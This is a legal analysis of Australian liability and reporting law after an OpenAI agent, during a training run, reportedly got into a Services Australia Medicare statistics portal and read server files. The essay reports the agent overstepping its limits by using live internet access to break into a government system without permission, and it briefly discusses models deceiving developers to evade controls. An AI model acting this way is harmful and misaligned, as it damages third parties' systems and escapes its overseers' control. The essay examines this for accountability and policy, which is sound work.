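The states and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) have put nearly identical tests for carelessness into statute. Under the ACT's Civil Law (Wrongs) Act 2002, which could apply if a court located the wrong at Services Australia's Canberra headquarters, a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution only if:

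1. the defendant knew or should have known of the risk;
2. the risk was "not insignificant";
3. a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution.

On the third point, the court weighs the probability of harm, its likely seriousness, the burden of the precaution and the social value of the activity.

OpenAI might argue that the wrong happened in California, where its staff presumably set up the run, and that Californian law should therefore apply even in an Australian court. In *Voth v Manildra Flour Mills* (1990), the High Court decided that an accountant's alleged negligence took place in Missouri, where the accountant worked, although Australian companies said they had suffered the loss. The Commonwealth would answer that the agent, unlike the accountant, acted on an Australian agency's server.

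The words "should have known" make the first requirement much easier to meet than anything in the Criminal Code. A court could consider that OpenAI saw agents with disallowed internet access in late May, even if nobody passed the news on. Stone also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had complained about poor monitoring of tests months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and that the company ignored them. A general complaint that nobody was watching the agents properly would be powerful evidence in a negligence suit, whereas in a prosecution the complaints would help only if they showed awareness of the particular danger.

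OpenAI would want the court to define the risk narrowly, as the chance that an agent looking for a figure on skin medicines would find a flaw in a Medicare statistics server, because nobody could have predicted that. The Commonwealth would define it as the chance that an agent with live internet access would enter someone's system without permission.

Australian law favours the broader description. In *Chapman v Hearse* (1961), a car killed a doctor who had stopped to help the victim of an earlier road accident. The High Court held the driver who had caused the first accident partly responsible, although nobody could have foreseen the exact sequence. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American law, similarly argues that developers of AI agents should not escape liability just because the path to the harm was novel, complex or obscure. The article is about personal injury, so it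 supports the Commonwealth's case on foreseeability but not on financial loss.

The probability of a break-in on any single practice question was presumably tiny. But OpenAI was choosing safeguards for a huge number of runs, so a court should assess the risk across all of them. On that basis, the first two requirements are probably met.

Of the possible precautions, OpenAI would find it hardest to justify not restricting internet access, because it has already switched to stored web pages. Stored pages may make training less realistic, though, and OpenAI could produce evidence of what it loses by using them. Toby Walsh told Information Age that oversight of agents with internet access was "AI agent governance 101".

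Live monitoring is another possible precaution. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), Jason Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that staff could now intervene immediately and stop training if a model misused the internet. Monitoring has a real cost at OpenAI's scale. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review past incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors to search about 50 petabytes of data. Monitoring only the runs with live web access might have cost much less than this search of old records, and OpenAI would have to say how much it would have cost.

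The Commonwealth could not prove negligence just by pointing to the new safeguards and the apology. Under the ACT statute, taking a precaution after an incident is not by itself an admission of liability, although it can help show that the precaution was practicable. The statute also prevents a claimant from using an apology to prove fault. Even without such a rule, the High Court gave little weight to a seed company's apology in *Dovuro v Wilkins* (2003). The company had told canola growers that contamination with weeds "should not have occurred", but the Court did not treat that as proof of negligence.

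Kwon said much the same about the portal breach to a parliamentary committee, but the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 stops litigants from relying on such evidence to prove their case in court. The Commonwealth would need OpenAI's internal documents, which it could demand through discovery, where each side in a civil case must hand over relevant records. With those documents, it would probably prove that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care, as even the public evidence suggests.

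### Which costs the breach caused

The Commonwealth must show that its loss would not have happened if OpenAI had taken the missing precaution. Blocking access to the live internet easily meets this test, because the agent could not have reached the portal offline.

Causation is less certain for monitoring. On-call staff let another evaluation continue after the 27 June alert, so the company could argue, awkwardly, that an alert about the portal would have made no difference either. The Commonwealth would do better to rely on internet access, which satisfies causation.

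It must then separate the costs of the intrusion from the costs of having a flawed website. According to Information Age's timeline, Services Australia's cybersecurity staff worked to confirm the weakness from 14 September, with analysts working overnight, while repairs and security hardening were also under way. OpenAI should not have to pay for repairing a weakness that the agency would have had to fix anyway. But the agency only had to find out what the agent had read, and whether it had left anything behind, because of the intrusion.

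Much of this work fell to salaried staff, whom the agency would have paid anyway. In *Aerospace Publishing v Thames Water* (2007), after a burst water main flooded a publisher's archive, the English Court of Appeal allowed compensation for staff time because dealing with the flood had significantly disrupted the business. An Australian court could follow that decision, but it would want records of who did what. Stone found no figure, which suggests that the agency may not have kept such records or may not yet have added them up.

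The cost of the Signals Directorate's help may also be hard to recover, because assisting agencies is part of its public function. American courts have often refused to let governments recover the cost of public services from whoever made them necessary. In *City of Flagstaff v Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a federal appeals court rejected a city's claim for the cost of an evacuation after tank cars derailed. That rule does not bind Australian courts, and it fits Services Australia's costs less well because the agency was protecting its own server, much as a private owner would. But the cost of the wider review of government computer systems, which ministers chose to order, would almost certainly be too remote from the breach to recover.

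### The portal's weakness and a hypothetical award

If a claimant's own carelessness contributed to the loss, a court can reduce the damages by whatever share it considers fair. It compares how far each side fell below a reasonable standard and how much each contributed to the harm.

OpenAI could point to weaknesses in the agency's security. Martin reported, from archived copies of the site, that the portal had required no login for over a decade and that an upgrade in 2025 still admitted visitors as guests. Open access is normal for a service that gives the public statistics, but letting visitors run commands was the serious weakness. At the parliamentary hearing, Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. The lack of sophistication suggests that competent testing might have found the flaw. The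 failure to detect the entry suggests that the agency's monitoring was also weak, but that failure did not let the agent in.

The reduction in damages would depend on how the flaw arose. If Services Australia had ignored a warning or failed to install a known update, a court might reduce the award heavily. If the flaw was unknown and lay in software bought from a reputable supplier, the agency may not have been careless. In a claim for economic loss, OpenAI could also ask the court to assign part of the responsibility to a careless supplier or contractor. The Commonwealth would then have to recover that share of the loss from them.

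The figures below are invented and are in Australian dollars. They apply if the Commonwealth has proved its case and the court sets the reduction at 30 per cent.

| Item | Cost | Amount allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time on the investigation: 3,000 hours at $100 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Outside specialists | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Checking files and replacing passwords | $100,000 | $100,000 |
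| Repairing the flaw and strengthening the portal | $400,000 | $0 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Less 30 per cent for the portal's weakness | | −$180,000 |
| Award | | $420,000 |

If the court also refused to compensate salaried staff time, the award would fall to $210,000. Either sum would be less than OpenAI's daily spending on its review, which Information Age converts to $717,000. The legal costs of a contested case against a foreign technology company could easily exceed the award.

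That makes a settlement more likely than a judgment. OpenAI and Hugging Face were working together on remediation after the July intrusion, according to Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping*, a newsletter about AI governance. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has offered Australian governments and businesses credits from its US$1 billion cyber defence fund. The credits may be useful, but they would not repay what the agency spent. The government could accept them and keep any claim it has, unless it agreed to give that claim up.

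### Why OpenAI does not answer automatically for the agent

The claim described so far rests on OpenAI's own failure to take care. An easier route would be vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers liable for their workers' wrongs. *Capability is not culpability*, from the newsletter Outside Shot, proposes a similar rule for AI, under which a principal would be liable for whatever an agent does within the scope of its task.

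Australian law has recently moved away from that idea. The High Court of Australia's *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024) concerned a man who was sexually abused as a child by a Catholic priest. The lower courts had held the Diocese of Ballarat vicariously liable because the priest's position resembled employment. The High Court reversed their decision because the priest was neither an employee nor an agent of the diocese. The majority refused to extend vicarious liability to relationships "akin to employment", writing that "the answer is No" (quoted in the law firm HWL Ebsworth's *Vicarious liability in Australia*).

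*Bird* makes it very difficult to argue that OpenAI is automatically liable because it controlled the agent and created the risk. Lander & Rogers' *The High Court affirms vicarious liability is limited to employment relationships* explains that the Court said it was wrong to infer vicarious liability from fault or from a risk such as control.

Australia's rule on vicarious liability is stricter than the rule in Canada, New Zealand, England and Wales, Ireland and Singapore, where a relationship akin to employment can be enough, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (2025). Even in those places, the Commonwealth would have trouble holding OpenAI vicariously liable, because the agent is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong for which OpenAI could be liable.

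*Bird* left open the alternative of a non-delegable duty, which requires someone to ensure that reasonable care is taken, whoever does the work. A hospital owes one to its patients. Leder, O'Connor and colleagues, lawyers who summarised the decision, note that the High Court declined to consider such a duty because nobody had raised it in the lower courts. It would fit this case poorly anyway, because courts usually base these duties on a special responsibility for someone's safety, and OpenAI had no relationship with Services Australia.

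OpenAI can still be sued for the carelessness of its people. If a researcher negligently gave the agent live internet access as part of their job, the company is vicariously liable for the researcher in the ordinary way. If the fault lay in how the company organised its supervision, the company itself was negligent. In both cases a human failure caused the harm through the agent, so *Bird* does not prevent the claim.

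### Trespass, confidence, privacy and consumer law

Trespass to goods is the most promising alternative to negligence. It protects a person's possession of a physical object, here the server, from direct interference. The Commonwealth would not need to prove a duty of care, so it could avoid the argument over pure economic loss. It might not have to prove damage either.

The difficulty is showing that the interference was "direct". In the traditional example, throwing a log that hits a passer-by is trespass, but leaving a log in the road for people to trip over is not. Starting a program that then chooses its own route falls between the two. The claim would also be in doubt if an Australian court followed *Intel v Hamidi* (2003), in which California's Supreme Court rejected a trespass claim over a former employee's mass emails because they had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired their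 operation.

The burden of proof may help the claimant. In *McHale v Watson* (1964), which concerned a child injured by a thrown piece of metal, an Australian judge held that once the claimant had proved a direct injury, the defendant had to disprove both intention and negligence. If that rule also covers goods, OpenAI would have to disclose its records to show that it had been careful. The claim is undecided, but a lawyer drafting a negligence suit would be unwise to omit it.

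Breach of confidence protects secret information, including information taken without permission. In *Franklin v Giddins* (1978), a Queensland grower stole cuttings from an orchard to reproduce its unique nectarine, and the court treated the plant's genetic make-up as the orchard owners' trade secret. Source code, settings and any credentials on the server could count as confidential, but the published statistics could not. OpenAI has known since August at the latest that it held this material, so its state of mind in June matters much less.

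But the Commonwealth would also need to show actual or threatened misuse, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI has used or disclosed the files beyond reviewing the incident. The claim would be most useful for getting a court order that OpenAI delete its copies, including any in its training data. It is a weak basis for compensation on the present facts.

A claim under the new privacy tort in Schedule 2 of the Privacy Act would fail. The tort allows individuals to sue over serious invasions of their privacy that are intentional or reckless. The Commonwealth is not an individual, and investigators have found no sign that the agent accessed anyone's personal information. If it had, a patient could have sued, but Sparke Helmore warns that an individual could struggle to get evidence of what the AI company did and that it was reckless.

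A claim under the product-safety provisions of the Australian Consumer Law would also fail. These provisions make manufacturers liable for harm from unsafe goods, including software, without proof of negligence. But they apply only if the manufacturer supplied the product, and OpenAI did not supply this experimental model to anyone. They also cover only injuries, damage to household goods and damage to certain buildings or land, none of which occurred at the portal.

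### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, the operator of an agent would have to pay for the harm it caused, even without proof of fault. Australian courts are unlikely to introduce such a rule themselves. In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), the High Court abolished an old rule that imposed strict liability when dangerous things escaped from land, and made negligence the test instead.

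Parliament can impose liability without fault where the courts will not. The Damage by Aircraft Act 1999, for example, makes aircraft operators liable for damage that a crash causes on the ground, even if they were not careless. A householder under a flight path gets nothing from the flight and cannot make it safer. Services Australia was in a similar position when OpenAI's agent breached its systems, although it could have improved its portal.

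The main economic argument for strict liability concerns harm that remains after a company has taken reasonable care. Suppose again that one run in 100 million ends in a break-in, and that each break-in costs the victim $500,000. The average cost to outsiders is then half a cent per run. If the only effective precaution costs one cent per run, a court might decide that the company was not negligent in going without it. Two billion runs would still be expected to cause about 20 break-ins and $10 million in losses, which the victims would bear. Strict liability would make the company bear those losses instead, giving it a reason to look for a cheaper precaution or do fewer runs. The economist Steven Shavell explained how liability rules affect the amount of a risky activity in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

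Strict liability would also help claimants because OpenAI holds most of the evidence. They would need much less of it if they did not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to show whose agent caused the damage.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, applied the idea to advanced models in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil would treat training and deploying some of these models as abnormally dangerous, the category under which American law already imposes strict liability for activities such as blasting. If someone objected that reading settings files on a statistics server is nothing like blasting, Weil would reply that small failures can reveal a risk of very large ones. Weil would also allow extra damages in some smaller cases where the same conduct risked a disaster too big for any company to pay for. When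 the inquiry asked whether an OpenAI model could breach water, gas or oil facilities, Kwon said the company did not know, because it would depend on each facility's security, Xinhua reported. That answer makes the comparison with blasting more plausible than the portal breach alone does.

Other scholars would keep fault but change how courts assess it. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower a company's duty of care. A human researcher who ran commands on a government server to find a spending figure would plainly have acted wrongly. Judging the AI agent's conduct by the same standard and attributing it to OpenAI would fill the gap that *Bird* leaves, without making operators pay for accidents that no reasonable person would have prevented. For the portal breach, the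 result would probably be the same as under strict liability, since the agent's conduct fell far below what anyone would accept from an employee.

Kwon told the inquiry that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. Strict liability could weaken their incentive to do so, and a common worry is that owners would neglect security if someone else always paid. Parliament could keep that incentive by reducing damages when the owner was careless, as in negligence. Few agencies would neglect their servers for the chance of partial compensation anyway, particularly when a criminal or a foreign government might attack them before an AI company's agent does.

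The objection about openly released models is harder to answer. Free Systems describes a hypothetical agent built on a Chinese model that anyone can download, and run anonymously online. The victim cannot find the operator and seeks compensation from the developer instead, which could make companies less willing to release powerful models openly. A law that made only operators strictly liable would protect the developer but leave the victim with nothing. Extending liability to developers would give the victim someone to sue, but it would also make developers responsible for strangers they cannot supervise. Parliament could postpone that choice and still legislate for cases like the portal breach, in which the developer and the operator are the same company.

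A strict-liability statute would also have to say which losses count. The rule against recovering pure economic loss would still apply even if claimants no longer had to prove carelessness, so a law that covered only injury and property damage would not help Services Australia. If Parliament accepted Stone's argument, it would have to list investigation costs expressly. It would also have to decide whether to cover failed attempts, such as the one at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, because Stone points out that security teams have to check those too. Public websites constantly receive unwanted automated requests, and a right to compensation for each one would be unworkable. A minimum loss, or a requirement that the agent had tried to get past an access control, would keep the number of claims manageable.

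## Judging the delay in telling Australia

OpenAI's agent entered the portal in June, but the company did not contact Services Australia until September. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Albanese complaining about the wait and the "unacceptable" way OpenAI gave notice. Both complaints are fair, but OpenAI probably did not break any reporting law by waiting.

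### The 83 days before the email

Most accounts put the delay at 84 days. Stone divides it into 54 days before OpenAI discovered the entry on 11 August and 30 more before it notified the government on 10 September. That count mixes time zones, because the June and August dates are Californian and the September date is Australian. The timeline in Information Age puts the email notifying the government at 2.42 am on 10 September in Canberra, which was the morning of 9 September in California. By either country's dates, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the entry and 29 to report it, a total of 83.

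Some of the later dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relied on reporting by the *Guardian*.

| Date in Canberra, 2026 | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the entry by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
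| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 4 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the cyber coordinators know by about this date | 4 |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 3 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 2 |

OpenAI apparently did not know about the entry for the first 54 days, so the criticism of that period is that it was not watching its agents properly, which belongs to the negligence case. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI said it wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account.

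That reasoning has some merit, because a hasty warning can send an agency looking for the wrong thing. But OpenAI eventually sent a five-paragraph email, and 18 days later it contradicted the email's account of the credentials. The company could have sent a short warning in August and the details afterwards. It has since conceded that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner". It was also able to publish its account of the Hugging Face intrusion on 26 August, about halfway through the 29 days.

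OpenAI sent the email to the agency's public inbox for security reports, the normal channel for a researcher who has noticed a flaw. But OpenAI's own model had used this flaw, so the company should have telephoned someone senior.

OpenAI knew whom to contact in the Australian government. In emails released by Australia's industry department, DISR (2026), an OpenAI representative sent officials a confidential brief about the company's planned Australian office and invited a comment from the minister. Stone adds that OpenAI had roughly 75 staff in Australia and a lobbying firm with four registered lobbyists.

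Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman before the email arrived. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, but Marles did not know whether Altman was aware of it. If Altman knew, OpenAI withheld the news from a minister in person. If he did not, nobody had told the chief executive about an intrusion into a government server that OpenAI's security team had recorded weeks earlier.

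### The nine days inside the government

The emails and texts that Katy Gallagher tabled at Senator Fatima Payman's request show that the government was slow too. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, yet nobody noticed the email on the day it arrived. Staff found it on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after OpenAI had sent it, and on Monday began testing whether the flaw was real.

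The agency told the Signals Directorate reasonably quickly, on Tuesday 15 September, the day it confirmed the flaw. The news then took four more days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email, but the agency did not contact the company for details until 12 days after receiving the email. According to Information Age, the messages show staffers worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

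This weakens any claim that OpenAI is responsible for harm after 10 September that a faster official response would have prevented. It does not excuse the company's 83-day delay, which had already happened.

### Australia's reporting laws

Three sets of Australian reporting rules look relevant. They apply to organisations that hold data, run important systems or pay ransoms. None requires an intruder to report itself, which is understandable because most intruders are criminals who would ignore such a rule.

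The notifiable data breach scheme, in the Privacy Act 1988, covers government agencies and most larger businesses. An organisation must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if someone gains unauthorised access to personal information it holds and serious harm is likely. It has up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach and must then give notice as soon as practicable. Investigators have found no access to personal information at the portal, so the scheme does not apply. Even if the agent had read patient records, Services Australia, which holds those records, would have had to give notice.

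The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 has much shorter deadlines. The operator of a critical asset must report an incident within 12 hours of learning of it if it has significantly affected the asset's availability, and within 72 hours if the effect is less serious. The Act covers sectors such as energy, water, hospitals and data storage, but not government administration, and it generally excludes Commonwealth-owned assets. A private firm hosting the portal's data might have had its own duty to report, but OpenAI was not the host.

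The main reporting rule in the Cyber Security Act 2024 covers ransomware payments, not cyber incidents in general. A business with annual turnover above $3 million, or the operator of a critical asset, must report such a payment within 72 hours. Nobody demanded or paid a ransom here. The Act also lets organisations affected by an incident voluntarily share information with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, and it limits how the government may use that information.

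### California and the European Union

Foreign law is more relevant because it regulates AI developers directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and OpenAI is almost certainly one of them. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

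The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than US$1 billion in damage. The definition lists a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight as one way such harm could happen. The portal breach was this kind of event, but it was far too small to meet the definition.

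SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. There is no public evidence that the portal agent deceived OpenAI. If there were, the company would have had to report to California, not Australia, by 26 August.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to:

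- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The known facts do not fit any of these. OpenAI has also signed a voluntary code of practice that sets a five-day deadline for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. That description is closer to what happened at the portal, but a lawyer could dispute whether the breach was serious.

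The AI Act may also not apply because OpenAI's model was experimental and for internal use. The Act covers models that a company places on the European market and exempts research and testing before then. However, the Commission's guidelines treat later development from the same large initial training run as part of one model's life cycle. If the experimental model shared that run with a product already on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the Act covered it.

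Harvey and Youssef, in *'Never bring a knife to a gunfight'*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on the hacking incidents they disclosed in July. This suggests the companies were willing to speak to a regulator with power over them, but it does not prove that the law required the briefing.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Did OpenAI have to report the portal breach? |
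|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifiable data breach scheme | Holder of personal information | Unauthorised access likely to cause serious harm | Up to 30 days to assess, then as soon as practicable | No |
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Operator of a critical asset | Cyber incident affecting the asset | 12 or 72 hours | No |
| Cyber Security Act | Larger businesses and critical operators | Ransomware payment | 72 hours | No |
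| SB 53 | Frontier AI developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No, on the public facts |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Probably not |

Because there was no duty to report, no one can be criminally charged for staying silent either. Under the Criminal Code, failing to act is an offence only if the law creating the offence covers omissions, expressly or by implication.

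### A claim for failing to warn

The Commonwealth could still argue in a negligence suit that OpenAI should have warned it sooner. People do not usually have to warn strangers about dangers, so someone who merely noticed the flaw in the portal could have told nobody. But a court is more willing to impose a duty to warn on someone who created or controlled the danger.

In *Hargrave v Goldman* (1963), lightning set fire to a gum tree in Western Australia. The landowner had it cut down but left it to burn out, and days later the fire spread to neighbouring properties. The High Court held the landowner liable for failing to deal with a fire that nobody had started. The Commonwealth could argue that OpenAI's position was worse because its own agent had caused the intrusion. OpenAI could reply that the landowner controlled the burning tree, but OpenAI neither controlled the portal nor created the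 flaw. A court could reasonably find a duty to warn, but the point is undecided.

The larger problem is proving that the delay caused loss. Services Australia would have had to investigate and repair the portal whenever the email arrived, so the Commonwealth must show that something got worse during the 29 days. Another intruder could have used the same flaw in that time, but nobody has reported that this happened.

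Lost evidence is a more realistic possibility. If the server kept detailed logs for 60 days, the logs of the June entry would have expired on 18 August, and a warning on 12 August would have saved them. OpenAI might then have to pay the extra cost of reconstructing events without them. If the server kept logs for 90 days, they would have lasted until 17 September. The agency had read the email by then, so failing to preserve the logs would have been the agency's own mistake.

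The contents of the email could matter as much as its date. In *Shaddock v Parramatta City Council* (1981), a council wrongly indicated to a property buyer's solicitor that no road-widening plan affected the land. The High Court held the council liable because it should have known that the buyer would rely on the answer. If Services Australia had left passwords unchanged because OpenAI reported no access to credentials, and someone had then misused them, the agency would have a good argument for compensation. OpenAI would answer that it had accurately reported what its review had found so far.

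No such misuse has come to light. A separate claim based on the delay would fail on the public evidence, which shows no additional loss.

### The apology and OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has apologised for the delay as well as the breach. It wrote in its September post that it "should have handled our response better", and at the October hearing it admitted that its initial responses "fell short", as Information Age reported. The ACT's rule against using an apology to prove fault limits how a civil claimant can use these statements. Even without the rule, a company's view that it should have acted sooner does not create a legal duty to do so.

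The post's factual statements are more useful. OpenAI gave the month of the entry, the approximate date of discovery and a list of what its model had retrieved. Hong Kong's Apology Ordinance expressly protects facts stated as part of an apology, but the ACT statute does not. A lawyer for the Commonwealth would try to use those facts and leave out the expression of regret.

Parliamentary privilege protects Jason Kwon's evidence to the committee, but Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI released his opening statement before the hearing. The Commonwealth could argue that the released copy falls outside the privilege, although the apology rule would still be an obstacle.

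The ACT's apology rule would not apply in a federal prosecution. A prosecutor can generally use a company's statement against it if the statement was made by someone authorised to speak for it. But the jury would normally see the whole post, including the denial of intention that Gibson reproduces. The post would therefore help the prosecution mainly on points where its case is already strong, and would make intention, the weak part of its case, harder to prove.

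OpenAI also promised to work with Australia on how developers and governments identify, disclose and respond to this kind of behaviour. Stone gives OpenAI some credit for publishing a framework for reporting misalignment and for pausing some work with its most capable models while it validated controls. These steps are voluntary, and the government could not enforce them as a contract because it gave nothing in return. They also let OpenAI decide which incidents to disclose, while Stone wants disclosure to be a legal duty.

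### What Australia plans to require

The government was considering such a duty before it announced the breach. *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, published on 18 September by the newsletter writer cmwlsn (2026), described proposed national rules that could require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents. Going by the nine-day count, the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach the next day.

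Albanese announced a firmer plan on 10 November. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies developing frontier AI (the most advanced models) would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. A new regulator could seek or impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosures about each company's safety framework among the requirements. Information Age expects the legislation in 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had not set a date for introducing it.

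On the same day, the government released a rapid review of how it handles AI cyber breaches and accepted all 18 recommendations. One was to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents. Accepting it did not commit the government to imposing that duty, but Albanese separately announced that notification would be mandatory. The review also raised the possibility of criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules, but these are less certain than the reporting duty.

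A duty to report misaligned behaviour would cover an intrusion by a company's own agent, which the existing Australian rules miss. It would probably also cover internal models, since the planned controls apply during development. But the details will determine how much it helps:

- **When the deadline starts.** If OpenAI had had 72 hours from discovery, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days sooner. The rule would have done nothing about the 54 days before discovery, and it could even reward companies for not looking. Parliament could avoid that by also requiring them to monitor their agents.
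- **Who receives the report.** News of the portal breach took nine days to travel from Services Australia to the Prime Minister's office. A report that went only to the new regulator could take just as long to travel the other way, so companies should have to tell the affected organisation too.
- **Which companies it covers.** The plan applies to frontier companies operating in Australia. An agent can enter an Australian server without its developer having an office, a customer or any assets in the country, and a regulator would struggle to punish that developer.
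- **How the government may use the report.** In *Environment Protection Authority v Caltex* (1993), the High Court held that companies cannot refuse to produce documents on the ground that they might incriminate themselves. A compulsory report could therefore become evidence against the company that made it. Parliament could restrict that use to encourage candour, but prosecutors would lose some of the evidence they most need.

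### Why a new offence would not cover June 2026

The High Court has held that Parliament can create crimes retrospectively. In *Polyukhovich v Commonwealth* (1991), it upheld a law that allowed Australian prosecutors to charge people with war crimes committed during the Second World War. After the Bali bombings in October 2002, Parliament made it an Australian offence to murder Australians overseas and backdated the law to the start of that month.

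Those laws dealt with killings that everyone already knew were criminal. Failing to report an agent's intrusion within a few days is different, because if OpenAI had asked an Australian lawyer in August 2026 whether it had to tell the government, the lawyer would probably have said no. Punishing the company later for following that advice would be unfair. Courts also presume that a new offence applies only to future conduct unless Parliament clearly says otherwise, and nothing the government has announced suggests that it wants an exception.

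The new law could still apply to old intrusions that companies have not yet found. If OpenAI discovered after the law began that an agent had entered another Australian server in June 2026, a duty to report intrusions once they are discovered could cover that entry. A penalty for not reporting it would not be retrospective, because the failure to report would have happened after the law began.

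## Deciding whether to prosecute in Australia

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a charge against OpenAI or its staff over the portal breach, or of a referral to the Australian Federal Police. Police do not always announce investigations, so one could be under way. The government said in September that it would look into a referral but has not announced the outcome.

### What the government promised and did

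Coker reported that on 24 September Albanese promised "urgent advice" on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the AFP. According to Information Age, he also told reporters that there would "obviously be legal consequences". Five days later, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the government would pursue criminal charges if possible, but had yet to determine who was legally responsible. Information Age reported that on 6 October the government was still considering whether the hack had broken Australian law.

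While investigations continued, Services Australia refused to tell Information Age whether it would go to the police. OpenAI did not respond when asked whether it thought it had broken the law.

The government set up a taskforce to investigate the breach and consider possible law enforcement and legislative responses. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) also led a rapid review. Albanese gave the review much the same purpose as the taskforce, so the two probably overlapped. OpenAI announced a separate Australian task force with its apology, to prevent future attacks.

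PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review name Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute, the Signals Directorate and the National Cyber Security Coordinator as partners, but not the AFP or the federal prosecutor. The review was to consider whether current offences, penalties and enforcement were good enough to deter AI-driven incidents, but its terms did not include whether OpenAI had broken the law. When the government released the review in November and accepted its 18 recommendations, the reported discussion of criminal penalties concerned future rules. There is no reported finding on whether OpenAI committed an existing offence.

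A separate forensic investigation could be more useful to a prosecutor. It was meant to find out more about the incident, including which other government systems the agent had affected, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But investigators who want to secure a system may not collect evidence the way a criminal court expects. Services Australia was already repairing the portal on 14 September. By the end of the month, the government had begun moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms. It had also told departments to review outdated systems urgently, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

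The repairs were sensible security work, but whether the portal's data was legally "restricted" depends on how the server was set up in June. If nobody made a reliable copy of that setup before the repairs, a prosecutor may have lost the best evidence on that point.

### From a complaint to a charge

Ministers do not charge people with crimes, so the Prime Minister cannot himself bring about the legal consequences he predicted. Normally, an agency refers a suspected offence to the AFP, which decides whether to accept the case, partly based on how serious it is compared with others. If the AFP investigates, it gathers evidence and sends a brief to the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions (CDPP), which decides whether to prosecute.

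The AFP can start investigating without a referral, but one from Services Australia would help because that agency holds the server evidence and can say what access it allowed. State police would ordinarily investigate the New South Wales and Victorian incidents under state law.

The CDPP makes its decisions independently of the government. The Attorney-General can give the Director instructions but must publish them, so a minister can't easily stop or start a case in secret.

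Private citizens can also begin a federal prosecution under section 13 of the Crimes Act 1914. Toby Walsh, who wanted Australia to prosecute OpenAI, could in theory do so himself. But a private prosecutor has little chance of getting OpenAI's internal records, and the Director of Public Prosecutions can take over a private case and end it.

There is no time limit for charging a company with either of the two most relevant offences. Under section 15B of the Crimes Act, prosecutors can charge a company at any time if the offence's maximum fine exceeds 150 penalty units, the units in which federal law sets fines. Both offences have maximum fines well above that.

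### Whether Australian law reaches OpenAI's conduct

OpenAI's staff presumably set up the run in California. Australian law can still apply to them, because section 476.3 of the Criminal Code gives the computer offences the wide geographical reach described in section 15.1. The offences cover conduct that happens partly in Australia, and conduct wholly abroad if a result of it occurs at least partly in Australia. The agent read files on an Australian agency's server, so if the server was in Australia, the access was a result that occurred there.

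Section 15.1 gives a company incorporated outside Australia an extra defence if all the conduct took place in a foreign country that has no corresponding offence. This defence would very probably not help OpenAI, because both American federal law and Californian law prohibit unauthorised access to computers.

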